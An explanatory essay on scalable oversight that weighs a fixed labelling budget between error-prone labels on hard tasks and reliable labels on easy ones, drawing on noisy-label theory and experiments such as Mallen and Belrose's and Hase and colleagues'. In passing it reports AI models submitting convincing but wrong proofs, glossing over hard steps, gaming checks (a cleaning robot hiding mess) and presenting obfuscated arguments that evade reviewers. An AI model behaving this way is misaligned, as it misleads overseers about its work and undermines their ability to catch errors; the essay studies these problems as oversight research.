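# Should overseers supervise hard tasks badly or easy tasks well?

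## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Developers train AI systems partly on judgments of the systems' work. Someone marks an answer right or wrong, writes a worked solution, or picks the better of two replies. These judgments are called labels, and whoever supplies them is the overseer, which can be a person, a team, or sometimes a weaker AI model. Hard tasks take longer to label than easy ones, and overseers make more mistakes on them, so an overseer with a limited budget has to decide what to spend it on.

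Suppose an overseer wants a model to write correct proofs in research mathematics and has 100 hours of mathematicians' time. The mathematicians could grade the model's attempts at research problems, but they would often get the grade wrong. Or they could grade its attempts at textbook exercises and nearly always get the grade right. The second option relies on the assumption that a model that learns to argue soundly about textbook exercises will also do so about research problems.

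The two options yield very different numbers of labels for the same expert time. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty referees met for two days in June 2026 to judge 39 AI-written solutions to unpublished research problems. If the referees worked eight-hour days, each solution took about twelve expert hours, so 100 hours would produce about eight labels. Every solution had two or three referees. Using only one would produce about twenty labels, but nobody would catch that referee's mistakes. If checking a textbook proof takes a quarter of an hour, which is a guess, 100 hours would produce 400 labels. The exercises would have to be elementary, though. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI grading on university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading, and a third expert had to step in where two disagreed.

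The research labels would also be less reliable. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had different mathematicians grade the same AI answers to research-level problems on a scale from zero to three. In this small check, the graders gave identical scores in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. If each answer has a right score, at least one grader was wrong whenever two differed, so the average grader was wrong at least 22% of the time. Some answers may not have a single right score, since some of the disagreement was probably about how much credit a half-finished proof deserves. The error rate could also be higher than 22%, because two graders who agree can both be wrong.

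In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no mathematician has to read the argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The rest still needed readers, and even for the formal proofs somebody had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original problem. Overseers mostly have no such checker outside mathematics and some kinds of programming.

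Supervising hard tasks and supervising easy ones compete for the same hours. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) poses the question in nearly this form. It points out that data that is difficult to label takes more time, and so costs more, and has more errors in its labels, and that these problems become severe where labelling takes specific expertise. It notes that on sufficiently specialised physics problems, even people with doctorates or studying for them can be wrong as much as 40% of the time, although the problems have objective answers. Hard labels are therefore more expensive and less trustworthy, but they concern the task the overseer wants done.

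Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives a reason to expect the problem to get worse. As AI improves, models take on harder tasks, but the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate do not get harder. His example is an entire codebase written by a model, which may contain many subtle bugs, and people are not good at finding them all. Models also seldom report being stuck. Schmitt and colleagues found that they almost never declined to submit a proof, and often submitted convincing but incorrect ones. In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave wrong answers negative scores, so that submitting nothing would score higher than submitting a wrong proof. Models can also produce proofs and experiments far faster than experts can read them, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no known literature deals with scaling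 human oversight to such volumes.

### Where the overseer's label enters training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous amount of existing text and gradually adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No overseer grades anything at this stage. The model still learns a lot of mathematics, because the text includes textbooks and research papers. It also learns bad proofs, and pretraining does little to favour good proofs over bad ones.

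Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller collection of problems and worked solutions that the overseer has chosen. The label for each problem is its solution. Training makes each line of the solution more probable, given the problem and the preceding lines, even if that line contains a false step.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. The overseer's label is now a grade rather than an example to copy. This lets the model find solutions the overseer could not have written, but the model will also drift toward whatever gets a good grade, whether or not the grade is right.

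Reinforcement learning can use millions of grades, more than any team of mathematicians could supply by hand, so developers automate the grading. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's answer with a stored answer or runs a test on it, and the stored answer or test is the overseer's label. Developers can also train a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of the overseer's judgments and use it to grade everything else. These judgments are often comparisons between two outputs. If the reward model gives proofs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$ represents the probability that the overseer would prefer A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the overseer's actual choices as probable as possible. A reward model can produce many grades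 from a few labels, but mistakes in those labels carry over into the grades.

### Kinds of error, and what the labels have to accomplish

An overseer can be "often wrong" in two different ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among other obstacles to good oversight, slips caused by limited time or attention and mistakes that correlate across labellers.

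A random error is a mistake with no pattern that a model could learn. Suppose each mathematician misgrades one proof in five, independently of the others. If three of them vote pass/fail on a proof, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, about half the error rate of a single grader. Training on many such labels has a similar effect without a vote, because the errors push the parameters in no consistent direction.

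A systematic error recurs in a predictable way, and voting does not remove it. Abouzaid and colleagues report that their referees repeatedly complained about AI-written proofs that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". If graders are short of time, check the detailed parts closely and take the rest on trust, they will all pass the same bad proofs. Their grades then reward a simple pattern of skipping the hard step and being thorough everywhere else.

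Overseers seem prone to systematic errors on hard tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. They argue that training for human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They class proving a mathematical result among the tasks where experts reliably agree, which is in slight tension with the scores from IMProofBench, but the contrast with safety research is reasonable. Whether an error counts as random also depends on the model. A grader's bias toward a certain style of citation may be too faint a pattern for a small model to learn but easy for a larger one.

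What the labels have to accomplish matters just as much. A pretrained model may already contain everything needed to prove a theorem in topology, drawn from thousands of papers, but not use it carefully. Elicitation is training that gets the model to use knowledge it already has, while teaching is training that supplies a technique it lacks. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that easy examples elicit latent knowledge and skills in a way that does not depend on how hard the problem is. If that is right, the 400 textbook grades may provide most of the training the model needs, because they show what sort of proof the overseer wants and the model already has the knowledge of topology. If the model lacks that knowledge, the textbook grades will not supply it, and eight research grades will hardly do so either.

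Elicitation and teaching are difficult to tell apart from outside, since in both cases the model fails before training and succeeds afterwards. One clue is the amount of training. A dozen examples are too few to teach a model topology, so if it can solve topology problems after training on a dozen, it must have already known the subject.

### What "easier" means

Hase and colleagues list several things that can make a problem hard. It may take specialised training or a long time. People may be unsure of their answers, or experts may disagree although they accept that a right answer exists. Or the only reliable method may be slow and noisy, like a scientific experiment. The overseer's choice depends on how hard the work is to label correctly, which can differ a good deal from how hard it is to do. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh, who admits to not knowing cryptography well, suggests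 that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as difficult as AI safety research, and that people can judge the cryptography better only because they have put more work into the field. If so, an overseer might do better to look for difficult work that people know how to grade than for simple work.

The word "easier" has a second ambiguity. An easier task can be a separate, simpler task, like the textbook exercise, or a part of the hard task, such as a single lemma from the research proof. If the task is separate, what the model learns from it may not carry over to hard tasks. The transfer gap measures this as the accuracy on hard tasks that a model loses by training on easy tasks instead of equally well-labelled hard ones. If the task is a part, the mathematicians are grading a piece of the real work, but combining the parts can still fail, because the lemmas can all be correct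 without implying the theorem.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss both as ways to train AI systems for safety research, and raise a different concern about each. If the training uses separate tasks, developers can't directly evaluate the model on the hard task, so they have to predict how it will do there. If the training uses parts of the hard task, the conclusions about those parts will share assumptions and methods. Their uncertainties will therefore be correlated, and existing methods of combining the conclusions don't account for this well.

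### Where the question came from

The term for the wider problem, scalable oversight, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designer cares about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess. The paper treats oversight as a limited resource and proposes combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones. As a first experiment, it suggests letting a learner see its true reward in only 10% of its practice runs.

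In this 2016 version of the problem, the full evaluation is correct, and the only difficulty is the time or money it takes. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) instead defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. With such systems, a few hours of inspection might settle nothing. The overseer with 100 hours is closer to the 2016 version, since enough mathematicians with enough time could probably decide whether a given research proof is right. "Scalable oversight" now covers methods for both situations.

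Two lines of research have since addressed the overseer's choice. In one, researchers train models on easy tasks with reliable labels and look for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning improvement on hard tasks not included in the training. Hase and colleagues follow this approach. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) does too, and proposes training the grader on easy tasks, then using it to supervise another model on hard ones.

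In the other line of research, researchers keep the hard tasks and accept flawed labels. They aim for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trains on a weaker overseer's labels and becomes more accurate than the overseer. In the OpenAI paper behind this line, as Ansh describes it, a model trained with about as much computing power as GPT-2, from 2019, stood in for the human overseer of the far more capable GPT-4. Like training on easy tasks, this approach relies on eliciting abilities the stronger model already has. It also requires the true structure of the data to be easier to learn than the labeller's biases, which Ansh thinks is possible. Other researchers try to strengthen the overseer, for instance by breaking hard evaluations into simpler ones people can manage. Ansh would treat this work and learning from weak labels as one research direction, and wants anyone who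 proposes a technique of one kind to test it against techniques of the other.

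## What a fixed labelling budget buys

A budget that buys 1,000 easy labels might buy only 250 hard ones, and more of the hard ones would be wrong. To compare the two options, the overseer needs to know how many unreliable labels are worth one reliable label, and how much of what the model learns from easy tasks fails to carry over to hard ones. A short calculation can give both for yes/no labels, but only roughly, because it adds up sources of error that interact in real training and uses some invented numbers.

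### The value of a noisy label

Suppose a yes counts as +1, a no counts as −1, and the overseer flips each label at random with probability e. When the right label is +1, the overseer's label averages (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. Errors therefore weaken the labels' average lean towards the right answer, from 1 with no labels flipped to 0.9 with 5% flipped, 0.4 with 30%, and 0 with 50%.

Now suppose the overseer uses n labels to estimate how often a certain kind of proof is sound, and that sound and unsound proofs are about equally common. The average label is too close to zero by the factor 1 − 2e, so the overseer divides by 1 − 2e to correct it. The division also magnifies the chance scatter in the average. Scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the overseer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many noisy labels to match the precision of clean ones. This means that n noisy labels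 do the work of about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2e)^2$$

clean labels.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a theorem from which the same factor follows for training a classifier. Training reduces a loss, which is a number measuring how badly the model's output t fits the label y. They replace the ordinary loss ℓ with a corrected one. When both labels flip at the same rate, it is

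$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(t,y) - e\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label, so a classifier trained on flipped labels is still being trained to predict the true ones. But the correction divides by 1 − 2e, so the main term in the bound on the classifier's extra error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). For common families of classifiers, that term also shrinks as 1/√n, so multiplying n by 1/(1 − 2e)² cancels the effect of the noise. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses the same argument to convert noisy training examples into clean ones.

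The theorem guarantees only a minimum, so noisy labels may be worth more. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) also proves a limit that no learning method can beat, and in its general form that limit contains 1 − 2e rather than its square. On these bounds, a label with a 30% error rate is worth between 0.16 and 0.40 of a clean one, and the squared factor, which gives 0.16, is the cautious choice.

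Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, give some idea of how well the formula works in practice. They trained a 395-million-parameter text classifier to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. After replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, they looked up how many clean examples would have given the same accuracy. Each noisy example was worth 0.39 of a clean one when they trained on all 2,818 examples and 0.34 when they trained on half, compared with 0.36 from the formula. The agreement is probably partly luck, because each figure comes from a single training run on synthetic data, and the formula covers only yes/no questions, while many of theirs had more than two options.

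If the mathematicians used their 100 hours to grade about twenty research proofs, with one referee each, and their pass/fail grades were wrong at random 22% of the time, the twenty grades would be worth about six error-free ones.

Majority voting does not make error-prone labels a better use of the budget either. A majority vote of three graders cuts a 20% error rate to 10.4%, which raises the value of the label from 0.36 to 0.63. But using those three judgments on different proofs would be worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. As long as there are more proofs to grade, it is better to give each grader a different one. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves a similar result for deciding which of two yes/no classifiers is more accurate, where a single label on each of many items beats a majority vote on fewer.

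### Errors that more labels do not remove

All of this assumes that the flips follow no pattern. Khan and Misri also tried moving 20% of the labels to whichever wrong option the cleanly trained models ranked as most plausible. The value of an example fell to 0.16 of a clean one, less than half its value under random errors at the same rate. Even this figure understates the harm of systematic error in general, because an exchange rate implies that enough extra labels would make up the loss. If an overseer always passes proofs that skip the hard step, a model trained on the overseer's grades will learn to pass them too, even with a million grades. One proof in *Label Noise* (2024) uses an extreme case in which the noisy label is the same whatever the true one is, so no number of observations helps.

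Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, write systematic error into the formula as a separate term. They consider $n_g$ labels from medical experts and $n_w$ cheap labels from an AI model, and describe the trained classifier's error as

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{(n_g+\lambda n_w)^{\beta}} + \frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n_g)^{\rho}} + \varepsilon$$

Here λ is the number of expert labels that one cheap label is worth. Either kind of label reduces the first term. The second term is the cheap labeller's systematic error, which only expert labels reduce. The last term is unavoidable error.

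They tested this on images of lymph-node tissue that might contain cancer. The cheap labels came from BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, which was wrong 27.2% of the time. They scored classifiers by how often a cancerous image ranked above a healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten expert labels, a classifier scored 0.579, and adding 50,000 cheap labels raised this to 0.846. With 5,000 expert labels, it scored 0.970, but adding the same 50,000 cheap labels lowered this to 0.874. The cheap labels stopped helping at about 100 expert labels, roughly where the expert-only classifier overtook BiomedCLIP. When the researchers replaced BiomedCLIP's errors with random ones at the same rate, the classifiers scored between 0.938 and 0.958 with anywhere from ten to 1,000 expert labels.

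Some of the damage probably came from the training procedure. Xu and colleagues trained on both kinds of label together and weighted each kind by its number, so 50,000 cheap labels outweighed 5,000 expert ones ten to one. Patterned errors can also do less harm than random ones. On chest X-rays, classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's labels outscored those trained on equally frequent random errors by 0.027 to 0.044. Most of the conditions were rare, so the false cases created by random flips outnumbered the few true ones, while BiomedCLIP's labels were still informative because they roughly reflected whether an X-ray looked abnormal.

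Easy labels have their own limit, the transfer gap. A thousand more graded exercises will teach the model more precisely what a sound textbook argument looks like, but if research proofs require something the exercises never test, the model will not learn it from the extra grades. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) makes the general point that a learner could know its training data exactly and still not know how they relate to the data it will be judged on. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) identifies conditions under which labels from the training domain quickly stop helping, for instance when the target data vary in more dimensions than the training data. The transfer gap probably isn't exactly constant in practice, but treating it as constant is more accurate than assuming it shrinks with more labels, as random error does.

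### A worked example

If an easy label costs one unit and a hard label costs four, a budget of 1,000 units buys either 1,000 easy labels, of which 5% are wrong, or 250 hard labels, of which 30% are wrong. If the errors are random, the easy labels are worth 1,000 × 0.9² = 810 clean ones and the hard labels are worth 250 × 0.4² = 40, so the easy labels provide about twenty times as much usable information.

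How much that matters depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose n clean labels leave it with 100/√n percentage points of avoidable error, so that 100 labels leave ten points. Then the easy labels leave 3.5 points and the hard labels 15.8, so the two purchases break even at a transfer gap of 12.3 points. If training on easy tasks adds 5 points of error on hard ones, the overseer should buy easy labels. If it adds 15, the easy labels leave 18.5 points of error in total, and the hard labels are the better purchase.

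Now suppose some errors in the hard labels are systematic, because the overseer's considered opinion is wrong on 10% of hard tasks in ways the model can learn. The overseer also slips at random a quarter of the time. The share of wrong labels is still 30%, since 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. With fewer random slips, the 250 labels are worth 62.5 and leave 12.6 points of error. But the model also copies the overseer's mistaken opinions, which adds ten points, for a total of 22.6. The easy labels again do better, with 18.5 points of error. An overseer who knew only the error rate of the hard labels could not tell which case applied.

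The ranking also changes with the budget. These are the totals in percentage points, with a transfer gap of 15 points throughout:

| Budget | Easy labels | Hard labels, random errors only | Hard labels, some systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1 | 50 (a guess) | 50 (a guess) |
| 1,000 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 14.0 |

With a small budget, easy labels work better because the budget covers too few hard ones for the model to learn anything from. With a very large budget, random error hardly matters, and what remains is the 15-point transfer gap for easy labels and the overseer's 10-point systematic error for hard ones. A model that learns faster has the same effect as a bigger budget. If it needed a hundredth as many labels to reach a given error, a budget of 100 would give the results that 10,000 gives in the table.

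### Weak labels at a tenth of the price

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on how to divide a labelling budget. The experiment used standard tests of reading comprehension, science and common sense, converted into yes/no questions. A small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, was trained on 8,000 correct answers for each task and then served as the unreliable overseer, labelling further questions. The much larger Llama-3 8B was trained on mixtures of these weak labels and correct ones. Mallen and Belrose priced a correct label at one fictitious dollar and a weak label at ten cents, and measured which mixture gave the highest accuracy for each budget.

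In their basic method, the large model trains on the weak labels until it stops improving, and then on correct labels for a separate set of questions. With budgets up to $64, spending everything on weak labels worked best (what they call the quantity-dominant regime). From $256 to just under $1,024, a combination beat either kind alone (the mixed regime). From about $1,024 upward, buying only correct labels worked best (the quality-dominant regime). The boundaries are approximate because they tested only a handful of budgets.

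They explain the mixed regime by diminishing returns. At first, weak labels move the model in the right direction at little cost. Once the model has learned nearly all it can from them, additional money is better spent on correct labels. Budgets below the mixed regime are too small to buy enough weak labels to reach this point, and budgets above it are large enough to train the model almost to completion on correct labels.

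A comparison of methods on three of the datasets shows the same progression:

| Budget | Weak labels, as a share of all labels | Accuracy, basic method | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | all | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | all | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | about 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | about 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | none | 87% | 88% | 87% |

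The shares are those that worked best for the basic method. Weak labels are so cheap that making up 90% of the labels takes only about half of the $257 budget, and making up 30% takes about 4% of the $1,025 budget.

The prompt examples helped more consistently than any other method tested. Putting two questions with weak labels before each new question improved results by up to five points, and using correct labels in the examples instead made little difference. Uncertainty sampling uses the correct labels for the questions where the model, after training on weak labels, is closest to 50/50. It gained two points at the $257 budget, a difference within the experiment's margin of error, and nothing at the other budgets. It also delays the work, because nobody can start on the correct labels until the first round of training is over.

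The exchange rate from noisy to clean labels cannot explain these results. Van Rooyen and Williamson conclude from theirs that a buyer should spend the whole budget on whichever kind of data gives the most value per dollar. If weak labels are the better buy at $64, they should still be the better buy at $4,096, and a mixture should never win. In one of Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. If their errors had been random, each weak label would have been worth 0.16 of a correct one, and a dollar's worth of them would have been worth 1.6 correct labels, so correct labels would never have been the better buy. They were, which suggests that the small model's mistakes had a pattern, which the large model learned and the correct labels then removed. Training on the correct labels last may have helped with this, whereas Xu and colleagues trained on all their labels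 at once. But Mallen and Belrose used the weak-then-correct order throughout, so they don't show how much it matters.

Model size shifted the regimes. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. OpenAI's training service required at least ten examples for GPT-4o-mini, and ten were enough for 92% accuracy, so Mallen and Belrose could find no budget small enough to make weak labels worth buying. They regard their results as weak evidence that the mixed regime exists at every model size and moves to lower budgets as models grow, though they could not test this on GPT-4o-mini.

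Later work with other kinds of labels has found broadly similar results. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than classifiers trained on as many AI labels. Using 11,451 AI labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Many users would accept that gap, since the AI labels cost less than 70 cents in total. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes combining human and automatic labelling on a far larger scale to train reward models. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. The human-verified comparisons were a couple of percent of the data but accounted for most of the improvement.

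The mixture may not need to be tuned precisely. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies the related question of how to divide an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A wide range of divisions came within 2 to 10% of the best result, and the range widened as models grew. A small model could be used to find the range for a large one. This also held when the two kinds of annotation had different prices.

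Cheap labels can also be accurate but less informative. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers specialists who cannot pick the right answer to a question that spans several fields but can rule out an answer in their own. The paper works out how many of these exclusions it takes to measure a model's accuracy as precisely as with ordinary labels, which identify the right answer. Its definitions imply a ratio of (K − 2 + A)/A exclusions per ordinary label, for K options and a model with accuracy A. With four options and a model that is right half the time, the ratio is five, so exclusions are the better purchase if each costs less than a fifth as much as an ordinary label.

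Mallen and Belrose's experiment only partly answers whether overseers should supervise hard tasks badly or easy tasks well. They varied label quality but used the same kind of question for the weak labels, the correct labels and the test, with no deliberate step from easy to hard. They suggest easy-to-hard generalization as a direction for later work. Hase and colleagues vary difficulty as well as price and label noise.

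*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) is a theoretical analysis of a learner that can buy examples from a source domain or the target domain at different prices. It gives a procedure for buying them at close to the lowest possible cost. When source examples are cheap and informative enough, the procedure buys very few target labels. *Help Me Help You* (2024) distinguishes cases where one dataset alone determines how quickly error falls from cases where combining the two makes it fall much faster. To use either result, an overseer would need to know how closely textbook exercises and research proofs are related for a particular pretrained model, and so far only experiments can show this.

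### Oversight as a matter of cost

Mallen and Belrose took their framing from a post by Shlegeris (2024), *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Shlegeris describes an AI that takes so many actions that people can't investigate them all thoroughly, though they could understand any one of them given enough time. The overseer therefore has to settle on a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseer can catch. He thinks this situation is more central to scalable oversight than the one people mostly picture, in which an AI's actions have subtle properties that humans are unable to understand.

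If an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole AI project, it makes no difference whether the check is impossible or merely unaffordable. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected in the review it actually got, but implausible that it would do so if the review used the project's entire budget.

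He concludes that if larger models need fewer examples in reinforcement learning, the best strategy may be to produce many fewer labels than developers do today and spend much more on each. He suggests imagining researchers who can produce a couple of labels themselves, slowly and at great expense. He also distinguishes between getting too few good labels for the money and getting them too late. Late labels leave AI agents waiting for approval and make training less effective when the model is learning from its own recent attempts.

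Shlegeris's conclusion that a faster-learning model favours fewer, more expensive labels depends on longer checking removing systematic errors as well as random ones. Let e(t) be the overseer's error rate after spending t minutes on a label. If all errors are random, the best t maximises (1 − 2e(t))²/t, the value obtained per minute. This expression doesn't include the number of labels the model needs, so a faster-learning model would reduce the total cost but leave the best time per label unchanged. If longer checking also removes systematic errors, the conclusion follows, because a fast learner soon gets all it can from the quantity of labels, and the best remaining use of the money is mainly to reduce the overseer's systematic errors. Careful checking probably removes many of these, such as passing a proof without examining its hardest step, but it won't remove a misconception that the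 overseer holds just as firmly after a week.

Mallen and Belrose's fine-tuning results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where it is less clear that larger models learn from fewer examples. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger models consistently learn mathematics from fewer samples, though the gains diminish as models grow. It also finds that reusing the same problems a moderate number of times works about as well as adding new ones, which favours spending more on each problem. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), however, a four-billion-parameter model was better than a one-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning but did not gain substantially more from it. The smaller model gained a good deal more from reinforcement learning when ten billion tokens of mostly mathematical text were mixed into its pretraining.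 Both models are small by current standards, but the result fits the idea that a model needs few labels when it already knows the subject. Size may matter mainly because larger models usually know more.

Commenters on Shlegeris's post questioned whether an overseer can evaluate a single action. One said it was unclear what it would mean to understand a maze-solving AI's left turn without understanding the whole route. The reply gave the example of an AI that submits a change to a codebase. A reviewer can read the change, the tests and the record of the AI's work, then rate the result and look for deliberate vulnerabilities. The commenter suggested that the claim was about subproblems that humans could understand given enough time. According to the reply, this was only partly right, because the reviewer needs to know how good the submitted solution is but does not need to know the best one.

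This exchange affects the unit of budgeting more than the argument, since an overseer can budget for each codebase change or maze instead of each keystroke or turn. But the price of a label does depend on how the work is divided, and people may have to judge divisions proposed by the AI, a point conceded in another reply in the thread.

A further comment supported the quantitative view but raised the problem of "obfuscated arguments", which comes from research on AI systems debating each other before a human judge. An AI can present an argument so large that even an honest and capable opponent cannot find the faulty step. If much of an AI's work is like that, extra hours of checking may barely improve accuracy, and the overseer would do better to use them on easier tasks.

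## Training on easy tasks with reliable labels

In the worked example with a budget of 1,000 units, easy labels were the better choice as long as the transfer gap stayed below 12.3 percentage points. To measure the real gap, researchers train a model on easy tasks, train a copy of it on hard tasks with equally reliable labels, and test both on hard tasks. Hase and colleagues did this in 2024 and found gaps small enough to suggest that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran a similar-looking experiment and concluded that training on easy tasks doesn't reliably help with hard ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured difficulty differently and compared easy training with different baselines.

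### The evidence that easy labels are enough

Hase and colleagues used four public sets of questions with known answers:

| Question set | Contents | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | Multiple-choice mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no trivia that requires combining facts | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts |
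| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

These splits use grade level or the number of reasoning steps. Four more measures also reflect what people find hard: an expert's rating from one to three, the kind of thinking a question requires (from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question and the length of the answer. The seventh is the average probability that several models of about seven billion parameters give to the right answer after training on increasing amounts of data. Different measures often marked different questions as hard. But the main model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of the measures, so each probably captures a real aspect of difficulty.

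The main model was the base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-70b, which was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The experiments used the labels in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved questions into the prompt before each test question and changes no parameters. A linear probe also leaves the model unchanged, but trains a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes internally for each possible answer. QLoRA is a form of supervised fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The probe and QLoRA normally used 160 labelled questions. The training sets had to be small because MMLU-STEM-5 has only 603 college questions and the researchers needed most of them for testing.

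To compare the results, they defined the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, or with no training. Suppose a model answers 50% of college questions correctly with no training, 58% after training on high-school questions and 60% after training on college questions. The SGR is then (58 − 50)/(60 − 50) = 80%, and the transfer gap is two percentage points.

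With in-context learning, the estimates for Llama-2-70b fell between 70% and 100% on every set:

| Question set | Measure of difficulty | SGR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | Number of facts | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 79% | ±60 |

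The margins of error are very wide outside ARC. The StrategyQA result is compatible with easy examples recovering none of the gain from hard ones, or more than all of it. This is partly because the SGR is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when training on either kind of example adds little. On MMLU-STEM-5, it was 109% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 75% for the 13-billion model and 97% for the 70-billion model, although easy and hard examples never differed by more than 0.4 points of accuracy. For the 13-billion model, that difference was a quarter of the gain from college examples, so the gain was at most about 1.6 points.

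The transfer gap is easier to interpret in percentage points. Llama-2-70b's accuracy on hard questions varied by at most 0.2 points on ARC, 2.1 on StrategyQA and 4.5 on GSM8K, depending on whether it was given easy, medium or hard examples. These differences are all well below the 12.3-point threshold from the worked example, though a different learning speed or price would change that threshold.

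GSM8K was the weakest case. Hase and colleagues report that the SGR also stayed between 70% and 100% with QLoRA, but only for the other three datasets. They defend the GSM8K result by noting that easy examples did as well as hard ones when the test included problems of every difficulty, but this is less reassuring for an overseer who cares about the hard problems. Hard GSM8K problems are hard because they chain more steps together, and research proofs are hard at least partly for the same reason, so the dataset with the worst transfer may be the most relevant to the mathematicians.

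The researchers also tested Llama-2-70b on college questions using much easier examples. The SGR, the share of the gain recovered, was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. The fall in accuracy is much smaller. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on the high-school and college questions together by 8.5 points, from 48.3% to 56.8%. If college examples raise accuracy on college questions by about that much, eighth-grade examples add 6.3 points and third-grade examples 4.9. It is surprising that third-grade science helps with college physics at all, but the decline suggests that the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions matters. Nobody knows whether the step from textbook exercises to research proofs is more like the step from high school to college or the one from third grade to college.

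### Hard labels at twice the price or twice the error rate

If the transfer gap is small, easy labels should be the better choice whenever they are cheaper or more reliable. Hase and colleagues tested both cases with linear probes. To test the effect of cost, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one and trained on 10 to 320 questions. Easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions in three of five comparisons. In the other two, which split ARC by kind of thinking and StrategyQA by number of facts, hard labels eventually matched or beat easy ones as spending rose, much as they did in the worked example when the errors in hard labels were random.

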